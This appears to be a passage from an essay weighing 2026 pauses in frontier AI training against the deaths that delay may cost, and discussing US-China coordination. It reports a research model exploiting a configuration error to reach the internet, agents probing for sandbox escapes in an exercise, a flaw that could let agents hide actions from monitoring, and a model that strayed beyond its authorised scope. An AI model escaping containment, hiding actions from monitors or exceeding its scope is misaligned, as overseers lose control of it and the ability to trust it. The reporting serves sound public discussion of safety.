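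As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asked for preparations that would make later coordination possible. It didn't call for a pause. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society "may need the option to buy time" to realise AI's potential. The signatories cited AI's benefits as a reason for care, but they didn't estimate what would be lost through a delay. Their request makes sense if developers are in something like our game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which no single company can risk slowing down alone.

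Individual companies did slow down a little. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

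OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming on 1 October.

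This is a small example of a pause that produced specific safety improvements and then ended. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the outside reviewers haven't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

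OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to the September Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

In November, before anything had gone wrong with its next frontier model, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS) reports that it also postponed the general release of some advanced models, though smaller research projects continued. Amodei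 promised to extend the delay if safety and security weren't good enough by January.

| Action or proposal | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Were lost benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing | – | To have the option of buying time | Benefits mentioned, no estimate |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's cyber capabilities | Only costs to its own research reported |
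| Amodei's essay, September | Nothing directly | He hopes for "an extra year or two" | AI speeding up AI research; Hugging Face attack | Benefits mentioned, no estimate |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got limited internet access | None reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Indefinitely | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None reported |
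| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model; some releases | At least six weeks for pretraining | Security and alignment | Benefits mentioned, no estimate |

These pauses don't refute the prediction that rivals will rush, because they barely weaken the companies' competitive position. Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same month as its delay. Lifland's group estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research and development continues in the meantime.

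The short delay also harms relatively few patients. About 7 million people die of ordinary causes in six weeks. But if powerful AI and its cures arrive only two or three days later, at most about half a million people could die who would otherwise have lived. Meanwhile, more than 100 people have weeks to work on safety. Moving staff to safety research may therefore lower the risk with fewer deaths from delay than stopping everything would.

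Amodei asks for an "extra year or two", which is far longer, but doesn't estimate how many people would die during the delay. Roughly 62 million people would die of ordinary causes in one year, or 124 million in two. If only people now alive count, the delay saves lives overall if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points for one year, or 1.5 for two. If the risk starts at 20%, safety progress that cuts it by a tenth each year would easily be enough, but a hundredth each year would not. Amodei expects the extra time to reduce the risk greatly, and if he is right, the delay is worth those deaths.

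His proposals probably wouldn't delay AI development that long, however. In his second essay, he suggests developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group projects that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its own 14-day version throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are uncertain, but all are well under a year.

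### Could governments make everyone wait?

The US government has already held back individual American models temporarily. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

The United States has not adopted a general slowdown. Trump rejected the idea in September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies signed that month, is voluntary, the Associated Press reported. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and a waiting period, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build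 it first. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and that change may improve the chances of such a law.

A law of this kind would help with rivalry between American companies, because each would know that the others had to wait too. It would also solve a legal problem, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination need government support. But a US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

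In September, the two governments agreed to hold talks about the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government's text uses "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The different names could matter if the countries ever have to define which systems an agreement covers.

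US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that their interests would not always coincide. He planned to pursue the exchange at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

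Shared tests and an incident channel could make it easier to agree later on a limit to how fast anyone builds AI, though they don't set a limit themselves. This is because countries that test models in similar ways can more easily recognise the same danger. The channel could also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

Amodei's policy towards China shows why a deal is difficult. He wants the US to cooperate with China on safety while still restricting its access to advanced chips. The restrictions could lengthen the American lead, which would give US developers more time to pause. But Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A government that sees a slowdown this way has little reason to believe its rival will wait too.
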